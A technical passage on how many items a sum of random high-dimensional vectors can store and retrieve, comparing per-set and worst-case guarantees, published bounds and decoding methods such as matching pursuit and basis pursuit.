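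## How many items can be stored when a typical set must be read correctly

A stored set is read correctly only if the dot-product test gives the right answer for all m possible items. Capacity, in this sense, is the largest k for which this almost always happens. More precisely, a per-set guarantee means that, for a set of k items fixed before the codebook is drawn, the test classifies all m items correctly with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw. The number of dimensions needed grows linearly with k but only logarithmically with m, a rule usually written as k log m.

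### The required dimension

Vompa proves that this many dimensions are enough:

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

Here k is the number of stored items, m the number of possible items, δ the accepted probability of failure and ln the natural logarithm. The tolerance ε is the most crosstalk, positive or negative, allowed in any item's score. For a threshold of ½, ε is also ½, because crosstalk within that limit keeps absent items below the threshold and stored items above it.

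The proof takes three steps:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, an absent item's crosstalk reaches ε in size with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/(2k)). A stored item has one crosstalk term fewer, so the same limit covers it.
2. By the union bound, the probability that any of the m items reaches the tolerance is at most 2m·exp(−dε²/(2k)).
3. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for d gives the formula.

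Vompa's item vectors point in uniformly random directions, so the entries of each vector are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality for random signs does not apply. Vompa instead compares the dot product of two such vectors with a normal variable of variance 1/d. The average of every even power of the dot product is no larger than that of the normal variable, which gives the same bound with the same constant.

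For 20 stored items among 10,000, with ε = ½ and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 160 × ln(2,000,000), or about 2,320 dimensions. The normal approximation gives about 1,800. Roughly 110 of the extra dimensions arise because the formula bounds crosstalk in both directions, although only positive crosstalk can make an absent item read as stored, and only negative crosstalk can make a stored item read as absent. The rest arise because Hoeffding's inequality is loose.

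Vompa's simulations support the lower figure, because the measured failure rate approached the normal estimate as failures became rare. The tolerances ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the results were similar when the entries came from a normal or a Laplace distribution (which has heavier tails) before each vector was scaled to length 1. The simulations used at most 512 dimensions, but the normal approximation should improve as d grows.

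Doubling the set to 40 items doubles the bound to about 4,640 dimensions. With 20 items, each tenfold increase in the codebook adds only about 370 dimensions, so a codebook of 10 million items needs about 3,430. Set size matters more because the standard deviation of the crosstalk is √(k/d), so d must grow as fast as k to keep it constant. A larger codebook doesn't change the standard deviation and only adds chances for a rare extreme score. A slightly smaller standard deviation makes such scores much rarer, so a few more dimensions make up for many more possible items.

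The number of dimensions needed grows much faster with precision than with codebook size. Reading every score to within 0.1 takes 25 times as many dimensions as determining only which side of ½ each score falls on, or about 58,000 dimensions in the example.

### Typical sets and exceptional ones

One codebook is usually used for many sets, and δ also limits the share of them that are misread. Each set of 20 items is misread with probability at most 1%, so a random codebook leads to errors on at most 1% of all such sets on average. Therefore, for at least 90% of codebooks, no more than 10% of these sets are misread.

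There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ different sets of 20 among 10,000 items, so even if only a tiny share are read incorrectly, that is an enormous number of sets. Someone who knows the codebook could search for one of these sets and store it on purpose. The guarantee therefore applies only to sets chosen independently of the codebook.

The guarantee for one set extends to a long list of sets with a modest increase in dimensions, as long as the list is fixed in advance. The union bound then covers every test of every set, so the number of sets multiplies m inside the logarithm. Reading a million given sets of 20 without error takes about 4,530 dimensions, less than twice as many as reading one. Covering every possible set takes many more dimensions, and the number needed grows roughly as k².

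### A better threshold

The formula uses the same tolerance for stored and absent items, which is wasteful when absent items far outnumber stored ones, as in the example. Vompa points out that the tolerances can differ, provided that some threshold still separates the two kinds of item.

Suppose each kind of error may use half of δ. Hoeffding's inequality then requires the threshold t to be at least √(2k·ln(2m/δ)/d), to protect the absent items, and 1 − t to be at least √(2k·ln(2k/δ)/d), to protect the stored ones. Adding the two conditions eliminates t and gives

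d ≥ 2k · (√ln(2m/δ) + √ln(2k/δ))².

In the example, a threshold of 0.57 reduces the proven requirement from 2,320 dimensions to about 1,790. Under the normal approximation, a threshold of 0.59 reduces the requirement from 1,800 to about 1,370. The saving grows with the codebook. If m grows while k and δ stay fixed, the multiplier of k·ln m falls from 8 towards 2.

### Earlier estimates

Plate had published an estimate of the same form by 1993. According to Frady and colleagues, he derived it in a later version by considering the probability that every stored item scores above a threshold and every absent item below it, then applying a bound on the tail of the normal distribution. In the notation used here, his estimate requires about 8k·ln(m/δ) dimensions. With ε = ½, Vompa's newer bound is 8k·ln(2m/δ), which differs only by a factor of 2 inside the logarithm. For the example, Plate's estimate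 gives 2,210 dimensions and Vompa's bound gives 2,320. The proof of Vompa's bound does not rely on the normal approximation.

In *Representing objects, relations, and sequences*, Gallant and Okaywe (2013) derived a similar estimate for a scheme that binds items with random matrices. Like Plate, they assumed that errors are rare.

Frady and colleagues dropped this assumption for their sequence decoder, which picks the highest-scoring of m symbols at each position. Measured in standard deviations of the crosstalk, the correct symbol's score averages √(d/k) and each wrong symbol's score averages 0. The decoder is right if the correct symbol scores higher than all m − 1 others. Averaging over the correct symbol's own crosstalk, h, gives the probability of reading a position correctly:

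p = ∫ φ(h) · [Φ(h + √(d/k))]ᵐ⁻¹ dh

Here φ is the density of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable is below x. The integral has no simple solution for more than two symbols, but a computer can evaluate it to any precision. When errors are rare, the integral leads to the approximation d ≈ 4k·ln((m − 1)/(2η)), where η is the probability of misreading one position.

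The multiplier is 4 instead of Plate's 8. Frady and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a different approximation of the normal tail and partly to the different task. Plate's calculation counts a failure whenever an absent item passes the threshold, even if the correct item scores higher and a decoder that picks the highest-scoring item would still be right.

Their conclusion that the earlier estimates were pessimistic therefore depends on the task. For listing a set with a threshold of ½, Plate's 2,210 dimensions are only about a fifth more than the normal approximation requires. The difference is much larger for sequences, especially if some wrong symbols are acceptable.

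### What half a bit per dimension counts

*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) puts the capacity of a sum at about half a bit per dimension. Capacity here is the information that the decoder's output gives about the stored sequence (their mutual information), summed over all positions and divided by the number of dimensions d, at the sequence length that makes this largest. A position with 27 equally likely symbols contributes log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, if the decoder always reads it correctly, less if it sometimes errs, and nothing if it does no better than guessing.

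Each symbol added to a sequence makes the others harder to read, but the total information keeps rising long after errors have become common. For an alphabet of 27 symbols, Frady and colleagues find a maximum of nearly 0.4 bits per dimension, about four times what earlier analyses had suggested. In 1,000 dimensions, their formula places this maximum at about 165 symbols, with roughly one in three read wrongly. With the same alphabet and number of dimensions, a sequence read with 99% accuracy can have only about 46 symbols, or 0.21 bits per dimension. For large alphabets, the maximum rises above 0.5 bits per dimension.

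Half a bit per dimension is therefore a poor guide to how large a set one can list without errors. Specifying 20 items out of 10,000 takes about 205 bits. With a threshold of ½, the normal approximation requires 1,800 dimensions, so the sum stores about 0.11 bits per dimension. To use the full half bit without errors, one would have to add redundancy to the sequence itself, as an error-correcting code does. The half-bit figure also leaves out the codebook and counts each entry of the sum as one unit, although an entry that adds up 165 signs takes several bits to store.

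The figure applies to several schemes because the distribution of the entries affects signal and crosstalk in the same way, so their ratio approaches √(d/k) as k grows. The simulations by Frady and colleagues covered random signs, normally distributed entries, complex numbers of length 1 and binding by random matrices. In the 2017 paper, a network that learned its own item vectors did no better. There is an exception in the 2018 paper for small alphabets and short sequences, where a trained linear readout removes much of the crosstalk.

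Adding vectors causes the loss. A single sign vector can store almost 1 bit per dimension, because nearly all of the 2ᵈ possible vectors can represent different items. In a 100-dimensional example, the maximum fell to about 0.5 bits per dimension with two vectors in the sum and to about 0.2 with many.

### Guarantees for other codebooks and for overlaps

The formulas so far depend on how the codebook was drawn, but the following condition can be checked on any finished codebook. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas and colleagues prove that a threshold of ½ reads a set of k items correctly if the codebook's incoherence is at most 1/(2k), which is 0.025 for 20 items. The crosstalk then can't exceed k × 1/(2k) = ½, even if all the overlaps have the same sign.

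This condition guarantees that every possible set is read correctly, so for random codebooks it requires a dimension that grows with k². Thomas and colleagues show that the dimension only has to grow linearly with k if the guarantee applies to any single set rather than to all sets at once. Their analysis covers all codebooks with independent entries whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and it holds at finite sizes. They note that earlier work either assumed a particular way of drawing the vectors or relied on approximations for large dimensions.

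Clarkson and colleagues derive the k log m rule from a theorem about the overlap of two sets. For sets of k₁ and k₂ items, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma keeps the error in the dot product of their sum vectors below ε√(k₁k₂), using a dimension that grows as 1/ε². Rounding the dot product to the nearest whole number gives the exact overlap if the error is below ½, so ε must be below 1/(2√(k₁k₂)). The required dimension is therefore proportional to k₁k₂. To cover all M pairs of sets with failure probability δ, it must be of order k₁k₂·log(M/δ).

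Testing a single item is the case k₂ = 1. With one comparison for each of the m possible items, the required dimension becomes k·log(m/δ), up to a constant factor. The theorem doesn't give that constant, so it shows how the dimension grows but not what dimension a particular design needs.

For two large sets, the product k₁k₂ makes the number of dimensions needed to find the exact overlap very large. If two sets of 50 share 10 items, then by the normal approximation, rounding their dot product gives exactly 10 with 99% probability only in nearly 70,000 dimensions. Listing either set correctly from a codebook of 10,000, also with 99% probability, takes about 4,500 dimensions. Listing both sets and comparing the lists is therefore a better way to find the exact overlap, even though it takes 20,000 dot products instead of one.

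### Simulated capacities of different schemes

Schlegel and colleagues compared the capacity of eleven schemes by simulation. For each scheme, they created 1,000 item vectors, added k of them, with k between 2 and 50, and retrieved the k items most similar to the result. They repeated this ten times for each combination of k and dimension, with up to 1,156 dimensions, and recorded the share of retrieved items that were correct. They then looked for the smallest dimension at which this share reached 99%.

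The required dimension grew almost linearly with k. In a second experiment, they held k at 10 and increased the codebook size m, and the required dimension grew roughly with log m. Both parts of the k log m rule therefore held for every type of vector they tested, although the constants differed. The table shows the dimensions needed for 15 single items and for 15 bound pairs in eight of the schemes.

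| Item vectors and sum | 15 items | 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse binary, binding by shifting segments | 320 | 410 |
| Sparse binary, binding by shifting the whole vector | 320 | 570 |
| Complex numbers of length 1 | 330 | 340 |
| Random signs, plain sum | 470 | 490 |
| Normal entries, Plate's binding | 510 | 520 |
| Normal entries, binding by matrices | 510 | 570 |
| Uniform entries, sum cut off at ±1 | 640 | 620 |
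| Random signs, sum rounded to ±1 | 790 | 780 |

The advantage of complex numbers depends partly on how dimensions are counted. Schlegel and colleagues count a complex entry as one dimension, while Frady and colleagues count it as two because it has a real and an imaginary part. By the second count, the scheme needs 660 dimensions, more than the plain sum of signs. However, this version keeps only the angle of each entry after adding, so it stores one number per entry.

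Sparse binary vectors, in which few entries are 1, also lose accuracy more abruptly when the set is too large for the dimension. Retrieval goes from almost perfect to very inaccurate within a narrow range, whereas with most schemes it worsens gradually. Schlegel and colleagues suspect this happens because the combined vector fills up with ones. When they limited the share of ones to half, the transition became more gradual. A designer who can't predict the size of the sets may prefer a scheme that degrades gradually, even if it needs more dimensions.

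Random signs needed 470 dimensions in the simulation, far fewer than they would need for all the tests on a set to be right 99% of the time. With 15 items out of 1,000 and a threshold of ½, the normal approximation puts that requirement at about 1,090 dimensions. The simulation's standard is easier because the decoder knows k and 1% of the retrieved items may be wrong. That allows an average of 0.15 errors per set, so about one set in seven can contain a mistake.

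The choice of standard changes the apparent capacity of a given sum vector several times over. For 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 possible items, these are the largest sets that meet each one:

| Standard | Largest k |
|---|---|
| All tests right with 99% probability, threshold ½, Vompa's proven bound | 8 |
| The same, normal approximation | 11 |
| The same with the best threshold, normal approximation | 14 |
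| 99% of the k highest-scoring items correct on average | about 25 |
| Any single test right with 99% probability, threshold ½ | 46 |

### Pairs and sequences

Binding lets the same sum hold pairs and sequences, because it turns each combination into a new vector that looks random. With sign vectors, multiplying "red" and "circle" entry by entry binds them. The product is a list of random signs, nearly orthogonal to both of its parts and to the product of any other pair. The memory is the sum of k such products. Multiplying this sum by "red" turns the product of "red" and "circle" back into "circle", since every sign multiplied by itself is 1, while the other k − 1 products remain random and act as crosstalk. For sequences, shuffling a symbol's vector once for every step of its position gives it a different, nearly orthogonal vector at each place. The earlier formulas therefore apply to pairs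 and sequences, with m as the number of possible combinations. The 10,000 items form about 50 million pairs. Testing every pair raises Vompa's bound for 20 stored pairs from 2,320 dimensions to about 3,680.

The formulas are only approximate here because the new vectors are not fully independent. For example, multiplying the product of a and b by the product of b and c gives exactly the product of a and c. Clarkson and colleagues allow for such dependence in their proofs, which weakens their bounds. For estimating the size of a collection, the bound for pairs contains the cube of a logarithm, while the bound for single items contains only the logarithm. For sequences, the bound grows with the square of the number of times the most frequent symbol appears. The simulations by Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the actual loss is usually small. Storing pairs instead of single items raised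 the required dimension by 4% for plain sums of random signs and by 2% for Plate's scheme. The largest increase was 78%, from 320 dimensions to 570, for sparse binary vectors bound by shifting the whole vector.

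## The higher cost of reading every possible set correctly

Under a uniform guarantee, every possible set of k items can be read correctly with the same codebook, without the rare exceptions that a per-set guarantee allows. If the readout uses one dot product per item, the required number of dimensions grows roughly as k² instead of k.

The two guarantees differ only in the order of their parts:

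- Per-set: for every set of k items, a random codebook reads that set correctly with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Uniform: with probability at least 1 − δ, a random codebook reads every set of k items correctly.

The per-set guarantee holds against an opponent who wants the test to fail but must name a set before the codebook is drawn at random. The uniform guarantee holds even if the opponent studies the codebook first.

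### How an opponent picks the set

The opponent chooses a target item to leave out of the set, computes the dot product of its vector with every other item's vector, and stores the k items with the largest results. Every crosstalk term in the target's score is then positive, so none of them cancel.

Vompa's bound allows sets of 20 among 10,000 items in 2,320 dimensions, with a failure probability of 1%. A single overlap has a typical size of 0.021, but the 20 largest of a target's 9,999 overlaps average about 0.066. An opponent who stores those 20 items gives the absent target a score of about 1.3, more than a stored item normally gets. Eight well-chosen items are usually enough to push the score past ½. The opponent can also hide a stored item by adding the 19 items whose overlaps with it are most negative, which lowers its score from 1 to about −0.25. Almost any item can serve as the target,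 and finding the items to add takes fewer than 10,000 dot products.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, turn this attack into an exact check of a finished codebook. An item's highest possible score when absent is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. Its lowest possible score when stored is 1 minus the total size of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. If each item may have its own threshold, the test is correct for every set of up to k items exactly when every item's highest absent score is below its lowest stored score.

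50 vectors in 25 dimensions can be arranged so that every pair has a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7, which meets the Welch bound. With four items stored, an absent item can score 4/7. A stored item with three negative overlaps also scores 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so no threshold separates the two cases. This codebook guarantees correct readings only for sets of up to three items, although Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show a set of six that can be read correctly.

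For 10,000 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the normal approximation gives four items as the largest size at which every possible set can be read correctly. The same number of dimensions is enough to read a typical set of 11 items correctly with 99% probability.

The uniform limit for random codebooks grows roughly with √d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that it lies between a constant times √(d/log m) and a constant times √d. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, computed it for random codebooks with m = 2d, using the best readout vector and threshold for each item. The average limit was 3.2 in 50 dimensions, 4.4 in 100, 6.2 in 200 and 8.9 in 400. A limit of 6.2 means that the codebook handles every set of six but not every set of seven. Increasing the dimension eightfold, from 50 to 400, multiplied the limit by 2.8, almost exactly √8.

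Arranging the vectors carefully helps more when every set must be read correctly than when only typical sets matter, because the largest overlaps determine the worst case and careful arrangement removes them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if all overlaps have the same size and meet the Welch bound, with m > d + 1, the limit is about half of 1/μ. For 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, this would be about 17 items instead of four. Such arrangements exist only for certain combinations of d and m.

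### How many dimensions are enough

Garg and colleagues study a more general problem than set membership. Each item has a value between −1 and 1, at most k values are nonzero, and the readout must return every value to within ε. A set is the special case in which all values are 0 or 1 and ε is ½.

Their upper bound extends the incoherence condition of Thomas and colleagues from ½ to any ε. Every overlap in the codebook must stay below ε/k, so that k of them add up to less than ε. By the union bound over all pairs of vectors, a random sign codebook satisfies it with probability at least 1 − δ if

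d ≥ (2k²/ε²) · ln(m²/δ).

The k² arises because overlaps shrink only with √d. Making each overlap k times smaller therefore takes k² times as many dimensions.

For 20 items out of 10,000, with ε = ½ and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 3,200 × ln(10¹⁰), or about 74,000 dimensions. This is 32 times Vompa's per-set figure and far more than the 10,000 dimensions that would eliminate crosstalk by giving every item its own axis.

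Part of the excess arises because the method limits every overlap separately, although an item's 20 largest overlaps are rarely all as large as the largest one in the codebook. Applying Vompa's bound to all 4 × 10⁶¹ sets of 20 items, treated as one long list fixed in advance, lowers the requirement to about 25,000 dimensions. The requirement still grows roughly with k², since the logarithm of the number of sets is roughly proportional to k. Random codebooks can't do much better, because below about 16,000 dimensions even an average item has 20 others whose overlaps with it add up to more than ½.

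The table compares the dimensions needed for sets of 20, with δ = 0.01 for the random codebooks:

| Guarantee | 10,000 items | 10 million items |
|---|---|---|
| One set fixed in advance, Vompa's bound | 2,320 | 3,430 |
| Every set, union bound over all sets | 25,000 | 48,000 |
| Every set, all overlaps below 1/40 | 74,000 | 118,000 |
| Every set, one axis per item | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

Random vectors with a uniform guarantee therefore need fewer dimensions than one axis per item only when the codebook is large. For sets of 20, the union bound over all sets gives a smaller dimension once the codebook has more than about 29,000 items.

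### Why no linear readout can do much better

Garg and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a fixed ε, any linear readout that is accurate for every choice of k items needs at least a constant times

(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

dimensions. The bound holds for any arrangement of the codebook, and it allows the readout to test an item with a different vector from the one that stores it.

The proof shows that if d is smaller than this, the readout gets at least one set wrong. For example, there might be a million possible items, with k = 20 and ε = ½.

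1. Make a table with a row for each readout vector and a column for each stored vector, and enter their dot products. The table has rank at most d because the vectors have d dimensions. Each diagonal entry is within ε of 1, since the readout must be accurate when only one item is stored.
2. Call two items a bad pair if either one's readout picks up more than ε/k from the other, which is 0.025 in the example. Now take any group of r = m/(4k + 1) items, here about 12,300. If the group contained no bad pair, its part of the table would have large entries on the diagonal and tiny ones elsewhere. By Alon's rank bound, its rank would then be at least of order (k²/log k) · log r, which is more than d. Every group of r items must therefore contain a bad pair.
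3. Draw the items as points and join each bad pair with a line. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of lines for which every group of r points contains at least one. The most economical drawing divides the points into r − 1 clusters of nearly equal size and joins all the points within each cluster. Each cluster has about 4k + 1 points, and the theorem guarantees at least 2km lines, or 40 million in the example.
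4. Each line stands for at least one table entry larger than ε/k. The m rows share at least 2km such entries, so some row has at least 2k of them. In the example, some item suffers large crosstalk from at least 40 others.
5. At least k of those 2k entries have the same sign. If the opponent stores exactly those k items, the crosstalk in the first item's score exceeds k × ε/k = ε, and the readout fails.

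The second step uses groups because applying Alon's bound to the whole table would give only one bad pair, and the opponent needs many items that all interfere with the same target. The last two steps find those items by pigeonhole arguments.

The lower and upper bounds differ mainly by a factor of log k, which comes from the log(1/μ) factor in Alon's theorem. The same log(1/μ) factor leaves the maximum number of near-orthogonal directions uncertain. The lower bound requires m to exceed 5k³/ε² so that Alon's theorem applies to the groups. For k = 20 and ε = ½, m must exceed 160,000, so the bound does not cover the codebook of 10,000 items. Its constant is also unspecified, so it gives the rate of growth but no minimum dimension for a particular design.

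The quadratic requirement on dimensions applies to linear readouts. Compressed sensing recovers the stored items jointly by a nonlinear procedure, and it can read every set with a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k).

### Storing with one vector and reading with another

So far, except in the lower bound, each item has had one vector, used both to store it and to test for it. Garg and colleagues give each item a storage vector and a separate readout vector. Crosstalk then depends on the dot products between each item's readout vector and the other items' storage vectors, rather than on those among the storage vectors.

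Suppose two items have the storage vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a dot product of 0.8. The readout vector (1, −4/3) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second. The readout vector (0, 5/3) does the reverse. We can therefore read both items exactly, although their storage vectors are only 37 degrees apart. But both readout vectors have length 5/3, so they amplify any noise in the sum.

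The same idea works for a whole codebook of near-orthogonal vectors c₁, …, cₘ if we add two axes, one for storage and one for readout. Each item's storage vector is its c plus a component of 3 along the storage axis, and its readout vector is its c plus a component of 3 along the readout axis. The added components lie on different axes, so the dot product of one item's readout vector with another's storage vector is still the dot product of their c vectors. However, the large shared component gives any two storage vectors a cosine of about 0.9, while an item's own storage and readout vectors have a cosine of only 0.1.

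Garg and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which the two shared vectors are only nearly orthogonal to the rest. They show that with order k² log m dimensions, the cosines between different storage vectors can be arbitrarily close to 1. Testing for items with their own storage vectors would then give misleading scores. With 20 items stored, an absent item would score about 180 and a stored one about 181, so the shared component affects the scores much more than ordinary crosstalk does.

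Limiting the lengths of the vectors rules out the most extreme arrangements. If no storage or readout vector is longer than 1 and ε is close to 0, the two vectors for each item must nearly coincide, and vectors for different items must be nearly orthogonal. The restriction is weak at moderate accuracy, and with ε = 0.1 it excludes only cosines between storage vectors above about 0.55.

Separate readout vectors also can't eliminate crosstalk. Borobia and colleagues prove that if every readout vector has a dot product of 1 with its own storage vector, the average squared crosstalk between pairs is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). This is the same limit as the Welch bound, and the proof again compares the diagonal of the table of dot products with the table's rank.

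The distinction affects how researchers interpret neural networks. Sparse autoencoders, which estimate a network's features from its activation vectors, learn one vector to detect each feature and another to reconstruct it. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which vector is the feature's "true" direction. In their framework, a feature has both directions, and they can differ.

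### Yes-or-no items, biases and activation functions

Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound grows at the same rate when the scores only have to show whether an item is stored, rather than estimate a value to within ε. The scores can then be far from 0 and 1 as long as a threshold separates them, and the result holds even if every item has its own threshold.

The proof first rescales each readout vector so that an item stored alone scores 1, which means the item's threshold must be below 1. If k other items each contribute more than 1/k, storing them without the target gives the target a score above 1 and causes a false positive. If the large contributions are negative, storing k − 1 of those items with the target lowers its score to about 0. An empty memory also gives a score of 0, so the test can't reliably tell the two cases apart. The earlier counting argument shows that enough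 such items exist whenever d is too small. Garg and colleagues state the result for k < √m, but their use of Alon's bound on groups of m/(4k + 1) items requires m to be larger than about 4k³.

Neural networks usually add a constant, called a bias, to a weighted sum and then apply an activation function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neither step changes the rate at which the required dimension grows. A bias shifts the threshold, and an increasing function preserves the order of the scores. If the final output is positive exactly when an item is stored, then every score with the item present was already higher than every score with it absent, so a threshold alone could separate them.

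### Which guarantee matters in practice

If sets arise independently of the codebook, the per-set guarantee is usually the relevant one. In the example with 2,320 dimensions, the normal approximation predicts that only about one in 2,800 random 20-element sets causes an error.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed codebook and a randomly chosen set. If the vectors are spread evenly over the space and their largest overlap is well below 1/log m, the test can correctly read almost all sets of up to order d/log m items. With the same codebook, the test is guaranteed to read every set correctly only up to order √d items. Shi and colleagues point out that the k² bound concerns the worst error over all inputs, and that average accuracy can behave differently.

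A designer can prevent a deliberate attack by generating the codebook from a secret random seed, which restores the independence that the per-set guarantee needs. This protection weakens if the attacker can observe scores and learn which items overlap. The uniform guarantee is appropriate for a system that must publish its codebook and accept any set.

Even without an opponent, if the system misreads a common set, it will misread that set every time it occurs. Drawing a new codebook will probably fix that set, but the system then has to store all its existing sets again.

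Learned vectors lack this independence because training fits them to the combinations of items in the data. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions, in which case their crosstalk helps the readout. Reasoning about an unusual combination, such as "Christmas in July", requires reading the features without that help. A per-set guarantee for random vectors does not cover this case.

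Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published collections of directions from language models, most of them learned by sparse autoencoders. In every collection, they proved that for some feature, any linear readout with a threshold fails on at least one combination of active features. The proof needed 13 to 45 active features, depending on the collection. For the same number of random vectors of the same dimension, it needed 4 to 40 more. They stress that these are worst cases and do not show how often a readout fails on typical inputs.

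## Reading the same sum with stronger decoders

Crosstalk comes entirely from the other stored items, though it looks like random noise when each item is tested separately. Every item's vector is known, so a decoder that identifies the other stored items can subtract their vectors from the sum. The sum may therefore still determine the set when the dot-product test fails.

In the running example, with 50 of 10,000 items stored in 1,000 dimensions, even the best threshold leaves about 10 errors. But the probability that a random codebook contains two different sets of 50 with the same sum is below 10⁻²⁹⁰. Two sets that differ in one item have the same sum only if the vectors of the two differing items agree in all 1,000 signs, and coincidences between sets that differ in more items are even rarer. A decoder that tried all 3 × 10¹³⁵ sets would therefore find the right one. No computer could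 try that many, so the practical question is how close a fast decoder can come to recovering the set without errors.

### Subtracting the best match

Matching pursuit finds the stored items one at a time:

1. Compute the dot product of every item vector with the sum.
2. Add the item with the highest score to the list.
3. Subtract its vector from the sum.
4. Repeat with the remainder, ignoring items already on the list, until the remainder is zero or the list has k items.

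Suppose the eight-dimensional shopping list holds apples, bread and cheese. The codebook also contains milk, whose vector (+1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, −1) differs from that of apples in one place only. The sum is (1, −1, 1, 3, −1, −1, 3, −3), and the scores change as follows:

| | Apples | Bread | Cheese | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| After subtracting apples | listed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
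| After subtracting bread | listed | listed | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| After subtracting cheese | listed | listed | listed | 0 |

Milk is not on the list but scores as high as bread, so no threshold gives the right answer. Most of milk's score comes from its overlap with apples and disappears when the decoder subtracts apples. Bread and cheese then tie, and the decoder recovers the correct list whichever it picks first.

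The same procedure works on large sums because the first pick is much easier than the full test. In the running example, the highest score is about 1.5 among the 50 stored items and about 0.86 among the 9,950 absent ones. Each correct subtraction then removes some crosstalk from all the other scores.

A faster variant, often called explaining away, makes all its guesses first and then retests each item with the other guesses subtracted. In the running example, the 50 highest-scoring items include five or six wrong ones. After the subtraction, crosstalk comes only from the stored items the decoder missed and the absent items it subtracted by mistake, about 11 vectors instead of 50. Under the normal approximation, the expected number of false positives at a threshold of ½ then falls from 126 to far below one.

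Each wrong guess leaves two vectors in the remainder, so explaining away reduces crosstalk only if more than about half of the guesses are right. One bad pick can also lead matching pursuit to the wrong answer. If the list contains only bread and cheese, then bread, cheese and apples all score 0.75. If the decoder picks apples first and subtracts it, bread then scores 0.5 and cheese 0.25, so the decoder returns apples and bread. The nonzero remainder shows that a pick was wrong, but not which one.

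*Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li, 2018) traces repeated subtraction to Kanerva, who noted that it works only for small sets. The general version of matching pursuit also estimates a weight for each item, since items in a sum can have different weights. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits the weights of all the items picked so far after every pick, which makes the remainder orthogonal to each of their vectors.

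### Revising every guess in each round

Iterative hard thresholding can undo a mistake, because it reconsiders the whole list in every round:

1. Start with an estimate of 0 for every item.
2. Subtract from the sum the vector that the current estimates would produce.
3. Take each item's dot product with the remainder and add a fixed fraction of it to the item's estimate.
4. Keep the k largest estimates, set the others to 0 and return to step 2.

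The first round only selects the k highest-scoring items, a method that *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2008) analyses as "maximum correlation". The later rounds correct for crosstalk. With the three-item shopping list and a fraction of ½, the first estimates are 0.875 for apples, 0.625 for cheese, and 0.5 for both bread and milk. Suppose the decoder breaks the tie wrongly and keeps milk instead of bread. In the second round, the estimates are 0.47 for bread and 0.34 for milk, so bread replaces milk.

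A related method, iterative soft thresholding, moves every estimate towards zero by a fixed amount instead of keeping exactly k of them, so it does not require k as an input.

### A better linear readout

A separate readout vector for each item, as in the previous section, can pick up less crosstalk than the item vector itself. In the shopping example, milk's readout subtracts the fourth entry from the seventh and halves the result. This gives exactly 1 for milk's vector and 0 for the other three, so it correctly gives 0 for the sum of apples, bread and cheese, because milk is not in that set.

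The Wiener readout, also called the least-squares or minimum mean square error readout, chooses the readout vectors that minimise the average squared error:

1. For every pair of entries in the sum, compute the average product of the two entries over the sets that the memory is likely to store. This gives a d × d table, C.
2. Invert C.
3. Multiply each item vector by the inverse to get its readout vector.

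The inverse gives less weight to directions in which many item vectors overlap and more weight to directions in which few do. If the sum also contains noise, the noise adds to the diagonal of C, which keeps the readout from amplifying weak directions too much.

Frady and colleagues found that this readout greatly improves accuracy when the number of possible items is no larger than about d. In their sequences, that number is the alphabet size times the sequence length, because each symbol has a different vector at each position. The improvement faded as the alphabet grew. The gain was larger for lists of real numbers than for symbols, and a sum could hold nearly d real numbers with high precision.

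The limit on crosstalk from the previous section explains why the gain fades. If every item's readout gives exactly 1 for its own vector, the average squared crosstalk is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), while random item vectors already give 1/d. For 10,000 items in 1,000 dimensions, a better linear readout can reduce the average squared crosstalk by at most 10%. With twice as many items as dimensions, it can reduce it by up to about half, and with no more items than dimensions, the crosstalk can vanish.

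### Minimising the sum of absolute values

A decoder can also work by solving equations. The codebook and the sum give d equations for m unknown weights, so when m exceeds d there are infinitely many solutions. The stored set is a solution with very few nonzero weights. Searching for the solution with the fewest nonzero weights is impractical, but the decoder can instead minimise the sum of the weights' absolute values. Standard linear programming software can solve this problem, which is called ℓ1 minimisation or basis pursuit.

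For example, suppose three items have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the set contains only the third. The weights (0, 0, 1) reproduce the sum, and so do (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.5). Minimising the sum of squares selects (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), which spreads the weight over all three items. Basis pursuit minimises the sum of absolute values, which is 1, 1.4 and 1.2 respectively, so it selects (0, 0, 1) and recovers the set.

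The lasso is a version for noisy sums. It allows a small mismatch and minimises the squared mismatch plus a penalty times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Iterative soft thresholding is one way to solve it.

The choice of penalty can greatly affect how many words are recovered. Summers-Stay and colleagues averaged 300-dimensional word vectors learned from text and tried to recover the words from a dictionary of 100,000. Looking up the nearest dictionary entries recovered 2 words, and the lasso with one fixed penalty recovered 5. Their own method tried a full range of penalties, kept the 300 words with the highest weights and solved the resulting 300 equations exactly, recovering 36 words. They also report recovering all 90 entries of a list of fruits from one 600-dimensional vector.

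### When one codebook works for every set

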